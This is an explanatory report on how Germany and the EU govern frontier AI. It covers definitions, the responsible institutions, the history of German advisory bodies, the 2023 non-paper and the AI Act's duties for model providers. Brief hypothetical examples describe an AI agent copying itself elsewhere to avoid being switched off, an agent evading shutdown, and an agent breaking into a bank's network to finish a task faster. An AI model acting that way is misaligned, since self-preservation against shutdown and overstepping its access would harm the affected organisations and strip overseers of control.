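# German AI policy and the national governance of frontier AI

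## What is frontier AI, and who decides on it in Germany?

Frontier AI is a policy term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, so German policy is largely about how German authorities can get access to foreign models and what they can do if one turns out to be dangerous.

No single body in Germany is responsible for frontier AI. The European Commission supervises the models. German authorities supervise most of the products companies build on them, under a national law (the KI-MIG) that took effect on 29 July 2026. The federal government is responsible for national security. Its institute for this purpose, AISI Deutschland in Berlin, has existed since 31 August 2026. It studies advanced models and advises the government. All these bodies have to weigh the harm AI already causes against catastrophes that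 more capable models might cause, including human extinction.

### The terms

"Frontier AI" has no legal threshold. The term covers models at or near the top in capability, and a model no longer qualifies once newer ones overtake it. In June 2026, German ministers cited Claude Mythos, from the US company Anthropic, as their example. According to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*, Mythos had found security holes in various programs, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades.

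The federal government also uses the term for technology it wants to have. According to dts Nachrichtenagentur (2026), in *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor*, its AI plan of November 2026 treats frontier AI as a matter of securing access to the world's leading models and strengthening European alternatives. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, warn that a broad definition could overextend a body that has to test models for danger, but they also want it to look beyond general-purpose models. For example, a specialised model trained on genomes might help someone design a dangerous pathogen while being useless for almost everything else.

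The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model), such as the GPT model underneath ChatGPT, shows "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

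Under the Act, an AI system operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In practice, the term means the finished application, such as the ChatGPT chatbot or a program that ranks job applications for a personnel department. The distinction between a system and a model largely determines which authority is in charge, but people often confuse the two. For example, dpa-AFX lists ChatGPT as a general-purpose model.

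Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable GPAI models. Three conditions go into the definition:

- The risk must come from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
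- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

If a leading model can write working attack code against hospital software, and hundreds of products run on that model, a single gap in its safeguards affects all of those products at once. The legal category is defined by comparison with the most advanced models, so it moves as the frontier moves. This makes it the closest thing in EU law to a definition of frontier AI.

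The remaining three terms are not defined in Article 3. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. One example is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) that runs a company's servers and copies itself elsewhere when the administrators try to switch it off. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects, for instance from an engineered pathogen that leaves too few survivors to rebuild. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. Loss of control can also occur without a catastrophe, as when a warehouse robot ignores its stop button.

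Present harms are damage that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, privacy breaches and faulty decisions. A hiring tool that marks down women's applications is one example. The AI Act does not use the term "present harms", but its "serious incident" category covers the graver cases: death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment, when they result from an AI system's malfunction. Anyone who wants the Act to cover loss of control has to argue that its broad wording on systemic risk includes it.

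### AI safety and AI security

German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, so officials borrow the English terms. They use "AI security" to mean protection from attack and misuse, and "AI safety" to mean protection from unintended harm by the AI system itself. The dpa-AFX report illustrates safety with a product that triggers no dangerous actions and does not suggest a horror film to someone who asked for a children's film. As Pralle and colleagues describe the first phase of AISI Deutschland, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency, contributes the security side, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the safety side.

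Mythos doesn't fit neatly under either safety or security. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) connects wider German interest in the new institute with a public debate about cyberattacks on the country's financial system in which attackers might use Mythos. An attack on a bank is a security matter, but the attacker's chances depend on whether the model provides a usable exploit or refuses. That depends on how Anthropic trained and restricted the model, which a safety test would examine. If the model, working as an agent on a harmless task, broke into a bank's network because that was the quickest way to finish, a safety failure would have caused a security incident without anyone misusing the model. An evaluator who considered only safety or only security would miss part of each case.

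### What Brussels supervises and what Germany supervises

Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems.

Article 79 of the Act describes what such a national authority can do, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the article's current wording. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system against the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does nothing, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system on the national market. That measure counts as justified unless another country's authority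 or the Commission objects within three months (30 days where the Act prohibits the practice).

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026, shifted some responsibility from national authorities to the EU. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group. It also has authority over AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include certain high-risk systems and those in law enforcement, border management, finance and the courts. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that national authorities remain responsible for these.

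The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI runs it on its own model. If a German start-up uses the same model to build a program for marking school exams, the Bundesnetzagentur will normally supervise the start-up, while the financial supervisor, BaFin, is responsible for a bank's credit-scoring tool. A German authority that traces a fault to the model itself cannot order the model's provider to fix it. According to Pralle and colleagues, the Bundesnetzagentur can ask the Commission to use its powers where the agency's own market surveillance makes that necessary and proportionate.

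Article 2(3) of the Act leaves national security to the member states and exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Pralle and colleagues use this to argue for national capacity. The Act defines systemic risk in terms of the Union market and the value chain, not any one country's exposure. A model that was good at attacking control software common in German waterworks could therefore be a serious concern for the German government without counting as a European problem.

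The clause leaves Germany free to act but does not by itself require a foreign company to open a model for inspection. The federal government had no access to Mythos at first, and in June 2026 the BSI could report only that it was in contact with Anthropic.

This division affects how German institutions weigh risks. Most present harms arise where someone uses an AI system, and German authorities can issue orders there. Catastrophic risks arise mostly from a model's capabilities, on which German bodies can mainly offer expertise and advice, although the BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security. A German regulator could therefore spend most of its time on present harms even if it took both kinds of risk equally seriously.

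### The German actors

The National Security Council is the central federal forum for frontier AI as a security matter. It is a cabinet committee whose rules of procedure took effect on 28 August 2025. Under these rules (Bundesregierung, *Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates*, 2026), the chancellor chairs the council and sets its agenda. Eight ministers and the head of the Chancellery hold the other permanent seats. The research minister has no permanent seat and attends only when an item concerns her department. The council can make final decisions unless the Basic Law (Germany's constitution) or a federal statute requires the whole cabinet to decide. It can publish its decisions or classify them up to the highest level of secrecy, so the public may not learn of everything it decides about AI.

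A staff unit in the Chancellery prepares the National Security Council's meetings. Table.Media's *National Security Council* (2025) named Jacob Schrot as the unit's designated head. On 8 June 2026 the council decided to found AISI Deutschland. ZDFheute's *Merz will mehr Tempo im KI-Wettbewerb* reports that the council also set up an AI taskforce that summer, led by the digital ministry (BMDS).

The research ministry works separately. In June 2026 its minister, Dorothee Bär, discussed an AI roadmap with the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme (2026), an expert network on AI. Parliament's role is to legislate. The Bundestag passed the law implementing the AI Act on 11 June 2026, and the text then went to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, or Länder (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The new supervisory tasks in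 the table come from the announcement that the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) made on the day the law took effect.

| Body | Task | Minister or head | Lever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chancellery | Coordinates the government | Chancellor Friedrich Merz (in office November 2026); Thorsten Frei, head of the Chancellery (took office May 2025) | Sets the council's agenda; creates and reshapes ministries by decree |
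| National Security Council | Joint policy on national security | The chancellor chairs | Final decisions, unless the law requires the full cabinet |
| BMDS | Digital policy and state modernisation | Karsten Wildberger (in office November 2026) | Leads the AI taskforce; shares the lead on AISI Deutschland |
| BMI (interior) | Internal security | Alexander Dobrindt (took office May 2025) | Oversees the BSI; shares the lead on AISI Deutschland |
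| BMFTR (research) | Research, technology and space | Dorothee Bär (in office June 2026) | Research funding |
| BMWE (economics) | Economy and energy | Katherina Reiche (took office May 2025) | Seat on the council; funds for computing infrastructure |
| BSI | Cybersecurity | Claudia Plattner (took office July 2023) | Technical expertise; enforcement powers in information security |
| Bundesnetzagentur | Central authority for the AI Act | Klaus Müller (in office July 2026) | Market surveillance, complaints, coordination of other authorities |
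| Bundestag | Federal parliament | Julia Klöckner, president (took office March 2025) | Laws, the budget, written questions the government must answer |
| Bundesrat | Chamber of the Länder | Presidency rotates yearly | Takes part in federal legislation |
| Länder | Sixteen federal states | Their own heads of government | Media supervision; may delegate AI supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur |

### Why shared responsibility is slow

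Under Article 65 of the Basic Law, the chancellor sets the general lines of policy. Within those lines, each minister runs a department independently and on their own responsibility, a rule known as the *Ressortprinzip*. The National Security Council leaves this rule intact. The Bundesregierung's *Kernelemente der Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates (NSR)* (2025) places the council within the *Ressortprinzip* and contrasts the council with the instruments of a presidential system.

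The digital minister therefore cannot instruct the interior minister's officials, or vice versa. Where two ministries share the lead, as the BMDS and the BMI do on AISI Deutschland, both must agree to each joint step. If they disagree, the question goes to the state secretaries (the senior officials directly below the ministers), then to the ministers, and finally to the council or the cabinet, all of whom also have other matters to handle.

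Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, calls for a single lead ministry for the new institute, to reduce coordination and let the institute decide quickly. It proposes the BMDS, with the Chancellery, the BMI and the defence ministry involved. Bitkom has an interest here, since the BMDS is also the ministry for the digital economy. The argument about coordination holds regardless, but a single lead would have the drawback of leaving the BMI, which has the BSI and the security expertise, in a secondary role.

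The BMDS is an example of how long it takes to move responsibilities between departments. The chancellor created it by decree on 6 May 2025 from tasks that, according to the Bundesrechnungshof (the federal audit office), had been spread across several ministries and the Chancellery. A 2026 government answer to the Bundestag lists six departments that had transferred about 546 posts in total, more than half of them from the BMI. Another 14 posts from the BMI were still to follow in summer 2026, over a year after the decree. The research ministry is not among the six departments listed.

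AISI Deutschland partly supports the other side. Its first working unit was running under two lead ministries by early August 2026, two months after the council's decision. But by the end of that month, the government had not settled the institute's permanent legal form or where it would sit in its second phase. It is hard to tell from outside whether the shared lead is the reason, since those questions also involve money and rival bids from several Länder.

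The government's AI taskforce is meant to address the division of responsibility for AI among ministries. It counted about 440 AI measures across the ministries and found that some overlap. Its state secretaries are to meet at least once a quarter, according to mobiFlip's *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (2026). They can compare plans and monitor progress, but each ministry keeps its own budget.

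### Where the money sits

The federal budget does not list AI spending in one place. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation tried to reconstruct it and found titles (individual budget lines) with a clear connection to AI totalling a little over 800 million euros in the core budget for 2026. The research ministry, which has no permanent seat on the National Security Council, has 72 percent of that and the BMDS 14 percent, or very roughly 580 and 110 million euros.

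Of the 800 million euros in Agora's estimate, about 125 million are clearly for AI. Based on the explanatory notes beneath the titles, just under 400 million euros are for items related to AI, but 274 million of that belongs to mixed items, which also fund other things.

A hypothetical example shows how one budget can yield all three numbers. Suppose a ministry has a budget title of 50 million euros for "digital technologies", and the notes assign 20 million to "AI and robotics", 5 million to AI alone and the rest to other purposes. Counting whole titles gives 50 million, counting AI-related items gives 25 million, and counting only what is unmistakably AI gives 5 million. The widest count includes money for other purposes, and the narrowest leaves out the AI part of every mixed item, so the real figure for these titles probably lies between them. The shares of 72 and 14 percent come from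 the widest count. They show which ministries control the titles that can fund AI, so they don't apply to the 125 million.

All three figures also leave out the special funds that the government runs alongside the core budget, an omission that matters more than it used to. *Digital Expenditure Partly Shifted into Special Funds*, a calculation for Agora by the Mannheim research institute ZEW, found that federal spending on digitalisation rose in 2025 solely because of such funds, while the core budget's share fell.

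The draft budget for 2027, as it stood in November 2026, continues in that direction for AI. The largest AI budget line at the BMDS shrinks by about 9 percent. In the special fund for infrastructure, a budget line for distributed computing and AI, which the economics ministry administers, grows from 10 to 250 million euros.

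## Which AI risks did German policy address before 2025?

Before 2025, German policy on AI risk dealt mostly with present harms. Four official texts shaped it: the federal AI strategy (2018), the opinion of the Data Ethics Commission (2019), the final report of the Bundestag's study commission on AI (2020) and the German Ethics Council's opinion on humans and machines (2023). Their main subjects were opaque decisions, discrimination, privacy, work and the manipulation of opinion. Two of the texts mentioned AI with human-level abilities but set it aside. Politicians paid more attention to AI models themselves after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, often because they wanted Germany to have its own.

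### Who gave the advice

The cabinet adopted the AI strategy on 15 November 2018 and sent it to the Bundesrat (Bundesregierung 2018). The research, economics and labour ministries had drafted it after an online consultation, and the interior ministry, which oversees the BSI, was not among them.

In July 2018 the government had also appointed the Data Ethics Commission, whose sixteen members were mostly academics. The federal data protection commissioner was a member and, by his own account, brought the data protection view into its deliberations (Bundesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit, 2019). Klaus Müller, who then headed the national consumer federation and now heads the Bundesnetzagentur, was also a member. The government wanted the commission's opinion within a year. According to FIfF, an association of computer scientists, this was a challenge because the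 members came from different disciplines and used the same words in different senses.

The Bundestag set up its study commission (Enquete-Kommission) in June 2018. It had 19 MPs and 19 outside experts, and its report ran to about 800 pages with 71 dissenting opinions, according to Schröder and Röspel (2020), a trade unionist and a Social Democratic MP who were both members. The experts included Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom and Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

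The German Ethics Council is a standing body with 26 seats. The Bundestag and the government each propose half of the members, who may not serve in a parliament or government. The council published its 287-page opinion, *Mensch und Maschine*, on 20 March 2023 (Landgraf 2023, *Statement*). Judith Simon, a philosopher who had also sat on the Data Ethics Commission, led the working group.

### The harms they wrote about

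All of these advisers worried about opaque AI decisions. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) called explainable AI the key to public trust and promised to fund research on it. The study commission concluded that public authorities cannot use opaque systems such as neural networks where the law leaves them discretion. The Basic Law guarantees that courts can review what the state does, and to review a discretionary decision, a court has to know the reasons for it, which a neural network does not supply. An office could automate charging a fee that follows from a fixed rule, if a statute allows it, but not the decision to waive the fee for someone in hardship.

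Having a person sign off on the decision doesn't necessarily solve this. According to *Algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme*, the Data Ethics Commission distinguished decisions that people base on a computed result from decisions where the result leaves them little real room to choose. A caseworker who can overrule a risk score but has forty files to finish by evening is probably making the second kind of decision.

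Work was the other large subject. The labour ministry co-wrote the strategy, and a union representative sat on the study commission. The commission warned of deskilling, surveillance, more intense work and job losses, and wanted humans to keep making personnel decisions. Schröder later compared 21 union demands with the commission's report and found full agreement on 15, including a ban on autonomous weapons. He found no agreement on two, including whistleblower protection.

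The study commission also listed face recognition, political manipulation, filter bubbles and discrimination by algorithms. The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines*, the English summary of the 2023 opinion, has chapters on medicine, education, public communication and public administration, each with its own recommendations.

The strategy also aimed to protect AI systems from attack and gave the BSI a key role in building up expertise. It suggested measures such as redundant IT systems and conventionally programmed emergency software. These are sensible precautions for a factory or a power station, but they would do less against a model that helps attackers break into other organisations' systems.

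The advisers differed more on remedies. The strategy was largely a plan to spend about 3 billion euros up to 2025 and create at least 100 new professorships, although it also promised an AI observatory and safeguards for works councils. The study commission wanted to limit new rules to high-risk applications to avoid casting suspicion on AI in general. The Data Ethics Commission came closest to proposing a general system of regulation.

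### Five levels of criticality

The Data Ethics Commission's opinion contains 75 recommendations, according to Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*. The commission called for better-equipped authorities, a national competence centre for algorithmic systems and, in its best-known proposal, a scale of five levels of "criticality". The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission zum Umgang mit Daten und algorithmischen Systemen* (2019), describes the scale as a pyramid in which requirements rise with the harm an application could do.

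Criticality depends on how a system is used. The same image-recognition software would rank low when it sorts holiday photos and high when the police use it to search for a suspect. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed response | Illustration | Nearest class in the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None or negligible | No special rules | The program in a drinks machine | Minimal risk |
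| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a risk assessment, checks after the fact | Ticket prices that rise with demand, for everyone alike | Usually minimal risk; chatbots and deepfakes carry transparency duties |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Also approval before use | Prices that an online shop sets for each customer | Usually no special class; high-risk for life and health insurance |
| 4 | Serious | Also constant supervision through a live interface | A credit score on which nearly every lender relies | High-risk |
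| 5 | Untenable | Full or partial ban | A weapon that selects and kills people by itself | Prohibited practices such as social scoring; purely military systems are outside the Act |

The two schemes share the principle and the ban at the highest level, but they don't match exactly. At level 3, the commission had approval procedures in mind, whereas under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems assess their own products. The Act also relies on lists of uses, so a harmful application can fall outside the high-risk class if it isn't listed.

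Neither scale covers the model itself. A general-purpose model might write a birthday poem, reject a loan application or find a security hole, depending on who uses it and for what, so it doesn't fit a single risk level. EU legislators eventually addressed this by adding separate duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

The German proposal had some documented links to the EU's rules. The European Commission's *Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2020), the White Paper that preceded the AI Act, mentioned the five-level scheme while warning that separate national initiatives could fragment the single market. The White Paper's own plan distinguished only high-risk applications from the rest. The Commission's draft law of April 2021 was closer to the German scheme, with more risk classes and a list of bans. Paul Nemitz, a senior official in the European Commission's justice department,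 had also been a member of the Data Ethics Commission.

Officials in Brussels knew of the idea, but this does not show that anyone copied it. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen* notes that the EU proposal also rests on criticality, and that the concept already appeared in several other schemes. Officials could have taken it from any of them, or from ordinary product safety law. German influence on the Act's risk classes is plausible but unproven.

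### Superintelligence, loss of control and extinction

The AI strategy opens by distinguishing "strong" AI, which would match or exceed human intellectual abilities, from "weak" AI, which solves specific problems. The government based its strategy on weak AI, and the chapters on goals, research and innovation funding contain nothing on superintelligence, loss of control or extinction. In the research chapter, the government acknowledged that nobody can reliably predict how AI research will develop over the next few years, and concluded that it should spread its funding across many approaches. This uncertainty would also have been a reason to pay a few people to watch for strong AI.

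The Data Ethics Commission's opinion has parts on ethical and legal principles, data, algorithmic systems and a European path, but none devoted to superintelligence or extinction. The commission was concerned about people, such as officials, who merely follow a computed result. That concern is about control, but it isn't about loss of control in the frontier AI sense, because the official still has the power to decide.

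The study commission gave the clearest answer. According to passages that Schröder and Röspel reproduce, it concentrated on weak AI that was already in use or looked realistic within a few years. Its members chose this focus because they believed that no existing AI system came anywhere near human abilities, that scientists disagreed about how near one could ever come, and that such a development was very unlikely in the short or medium term. The German Bundestag (2020) describes AI in its English summary as a powerful tool "but ultimately just a tool".

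This was a defensible forecast in 2020. Its weakness is that it uses human ability to judge what deserves attention. A system can be far worse than people at most things and still be dangerous because it is very good at one, such as finding flaws in software. That was the worry about Claude Mythos in 2026, and it didn't matter much whether the model equalled a human overall.

Schröder found agreement on union demands that included a rule that AI must be provably controllable at all times. This rule would be very hard for a frontier model to meet, but it appears in a list about the workplace, alongside demands that machines never give people orders and that chatbots identify themselves.

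The Ethics Council's report has no chapter on superintelligence or extinction either. Its history of the field records philosophers' doubts about whether general or strong AI could or should ever be built. Armin Grunwald, a working group member quoted by Landgraf, made the main argument that humans act consciously, freely and with intentions, and that rules for dealing with AI follow from that. This is a good reason to keep responsibility with people, but it doesn't settle whether they can lose control of a machine, because a program could evade a shutdown without having intentions in the council's sense.

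Extinction risk was already a topic in German when these bodies began work. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a discussion paper by Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015), discussed superintelligence three years before the strategy.

### Did Germany start with ethics and come late to model capabilities?

A common account of German AI policy is that it began with ethics, data protection and product safety, and that policymakers noticed the capabilities of models late. People were already complaining about the early focus on ethics and regulation in 2018. In *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz*, Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) wrote that regulatory and ethical questions came first in Germany while China, France and Japan were announcing large funding programmes. The liberal FDP made a similar point in a motion to the Deutscher Bundestag (2018), saying that the government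 boasted of its Data Ethics Commission but had produced the outline of a strategy only that July.

The study commission's members stressed that existing law already covered AI, and they went through data protection, product liability, equal treatment, workplace safety and the rules for medical devices. Each of these areas of law addresses harm that a product or a decision might do to an individual.

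It is more accurate to say that Germany began with industrial policy and ethics together than that it put ethics first. The strategy has three goals of equal rank, and the first listed is to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI. The Bundesregierung (2020) updated it in December 2020 with the stated aim of strengthening Germany in international competition. The OECD, in its report on AI in Germany, says both versions aim for responsible growth and competitiveness. The governing parties took a similar line in their motion on the White Paper, *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020), which the Bundestag adopted on 11 September 2020.

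Some early concern also focused on extreme uses of AI. In 2018, an opposition motion in the Bundestag called for effective rules on social scoring and a ban on lethal weapons without meaningful human control. These serious dangers come from what a government or an army decides to do with AI, so recognizing them did not require a theory of what a model might do without being told to.

The second half of the account, about capabilities, holds up better, allowing for hindsight. OpenAI released GPT-3, which first showed many people how general a language model could be, in mid-2020. By then the Data Ethics Commission had finished its work and the study commission was within months of its final report. The explanation is harder to apply to the Ethics Council, whose opinion came out almost four months after ChatGPT and six days after GPT-4, though the council had started work on it well before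 either release.

The international debate shifted within weeks. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, dated 22 March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May, the heads of several AI companies and many researchers signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

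Part of the response in Berlin was about catching up. That autumn the CDU/CSU, then in opposition, tabled a motion that described AI as a key technology of the century and called for Germany to develop its own AI solutions (Deutscher Bundestag, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken*, 2024). Meanwhile, the government was resisting binding EU rules for foundation models.

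Germany also joined international work on AI safety, signing the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The government appointed Antonio Krüger, the DFKI head who had been an expert on the study commission, to the international scientific report on advanced AI that Britain had initiated that year. He was one of 96 experts who contributed, according to DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). By the end of 2024 Germany was contributing to the assessment of frontier models, but AISI Deutschland was still more than a year and a half away.

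The older way of thinking lasted into 2025. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025) still described current systems as far from artificial general intelligence, while acknowledging that the prospect raises deep questions of control. According to a Bundestag paper from the same year, systems that rewrite their own code typically count as high-risk AI, or even as a prohibited practice if they make uncontrolled autonomy possible. The paper cites Article 5 of the AI Act for the prohibition, but that article bans particular practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, and does not list uncontrolled autonomy.

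## What has Germany asked for in the EU's AI rules?

Germany has twice asked the EU for lighter AI rules, each time for different companies. In November 2023 it wanted to spare developers of large models from binding duties, and it mostly failed. In 2026 it wanted relief for manufacturers that build AI into machines and other products, and it partly succeeded. The EU's duties on frontier models resulted from the first dispute and remained in place after the second.

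### The joint paper of November 2023

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI by use and set no separate duties for the models that AI systems are built on. In June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls GPAI models.

That autumn the Parliament and the Spanish government, then chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed stricter rules for the most powerful models. The plan included red-teaming before release, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards, and outside audits afterwards, according to Jascha Bareis's Verfassungsblog essay *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). On 10 November Germany, France and Italy rejected the plan, and the talks stalled.

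Eight days later the three governments circulated an informal proposal, or "non-paper", which Agence Europe called a U-turn. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the governments wrote that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any second tier of duties for the strongest models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

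The paper proposed requiring developers to produce a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. A card might include the number of parameters, the intended use, bias studies and red-teaming results. An "AI governance body" could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report developers that broke the code, and the body would publish suspected breaches.

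Developers would face no penalties at first. If they repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency requirements, the EU could create sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment.

A developer that found its model could write working attack code would have met the transparency requirement by recording this on the model card, even if it then released the model. The three governments also expected the codes of conduct to protect models against abuse, but they tied later sanctions only to transparency. Their paper doesn't mention loss of control or catastrophic harm.

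Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) quotes an unnamed parliament official as saying, "This is a declaration of war." There was opposition in Germany too. The country's data protection authorities wanted binding rules for foundation models, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that a weakened Act would look like a "historic failure".

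### The ministries and Aleph Alpha

The economics ministry under Robert Habeck (Greens) and the digital ministry under Volker Wissing (FDP) were in charge of AI regulation, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report. An opposition document in the Bundestag names the justice ministry, not the digital ministry, as the economics ministry's partner on the AI Act, and cites the division of responsibility as a sign that the coalition could not agree on AI. Wissing said he was very pleased with the deal with France and Italy and that Germany had to regulate applications to play in the "top AI league". Franziska Brantner, a state secretary under Habeck, described the deal more cautiously as a balance between opportunities and risks.

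Both ministries wanted Germany to have model developers of its own, and the obvious candidate was Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up. It had released a language model, Luminous, in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. After that, according to Fortune (2024), its founder Jonas Andrulis frequently met Chancellor Olaf Scholz and appeared with Habeck to promote "AI made in Europe". In the month of the joint paper, Habeck joined Andrulis to announce the company's latest funding round.

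Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Andrulis also met the whole cabinet at its August retreat in Meseberg. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should cover applications but not models. The government then argued for the same position in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the influence of Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart Mistral AI was decisive.

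The access is well documented and took little money. Aleph Alpha's entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), lists spending of 30,001 to 40,000 euros for 2023 and about a third of one full-time post.

It is harder to say whether the company changed the government's mind. Germany's advisers had favoured rules based on how AI is used since 2019, the Commission's draft took that approach, and the larger industry associations wanted the same thing. Politicians were also worried about dependence on foreign AI before the meetings began. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, his statement for a Bundestag hearing in May 2023, reproduces a question from the digital committee. The committee noted that nearly three quarters of large foundation models came from the United States and another 15 percent from China, and asked how Germany could avoid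 becoming merely a buyer. Aleph Alpha probably gave ministers a specific company to defend and a reason to hold out so late in the talks, more than it gave them a new idea.

### Regulate uses, not the technology

Put together from the joint paper and the associations that backed it, the German argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI does harm through its uses, the idea behind the Data Ethics Commission's five levels of criticality.
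2. Developers cannot foresee what others will build on their models, so they cannot prevent all the resulting harm. Bitkom made this point in support of the joint paper.
3. A stricter tier for large models would measure the wrong thing, since size does not show how risky a model is. Bitkom argued this too.
4. Binding duties cost money and may expose trade secrets, which hurts Europe's few developers in competition with much richer American ones.
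5. The law should therefore bind whoever puts a model to a risky use, and developers need only supply information.

The first premise works well for many present harms. Whether a hiring tool discriminates, for example, depends heavily on the job, the applicants and how the personnel department uses the scores. The premise works less well when the fault is in the model.

A hospital that rents access to a model over the internet might find that a certain phrase makes the model reveal other people's data. The hospital could filter the answers or cancel the contract, but it couldn't retrain the model, because the developer holds the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). A thousand other customers may have to discover the same fault for themselves. Bareis similarly argued that the joint paper would have shifted the costs of compliance and liability from a few developers to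 thousands of companies and public agencies downstream.

Part of the industry agreed with him on this. The German AI Association (2023), which had more than 400 members, supported the government's focus on applications and rejected a separate tier for systemic risk. But many of its members build on other companies' models, and it conceded that without documentation they would face a liability risk they could not manage. It therefore wanted a short, clearly defined list of minimum duties for developers. Its concession extended to documentation but not to safety testing.

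Testing matters most for the catastrophic risks. A criminal who uses a model to attack a waterworks will not register as the deployer of a high-risk system, and loss of control could begin inside the developer's company before the model has any customers. In such cases, the second premise counts against the German conclusion. If nobody can foresee all of a model's uses, someone should find out what it can do before it is released, and usually only the developer can do this.

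The third premise has held up better, since a small model trained on genomes could be more dangerous than a large chatbot. That justifies looking for a better measure or adding others, but it doesn't justify exempting every model. The fourth premise, about who can afford to follow the rules, may be true, but it doesn't bear on where the danger comes from.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

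Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The day before, the law professor Philipp Hacker had told journalists at a Science Media Center (2023) briefing that the compromise on foundation models probably followed a Spanish proposal of 28 November. The deal has two tiers of rules for these models, a structure Germany had opposed.

Article 53 requires all providers of GPAI models to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on their models the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

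Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the models, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attackers. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). A common rule of thumb estimates this number as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word:

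- A model with 7 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^23 operations, about a twenty-fourth of the threshold.
- A model with 500 billion parameters and the same amount of text needs 3 × 10^25, three times the threshold.

The threshold creates only a presumption. A provider whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission but can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. This partly addresses Bitkom's objection about size. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold, so the stricter tier did not affect any German company at the time.

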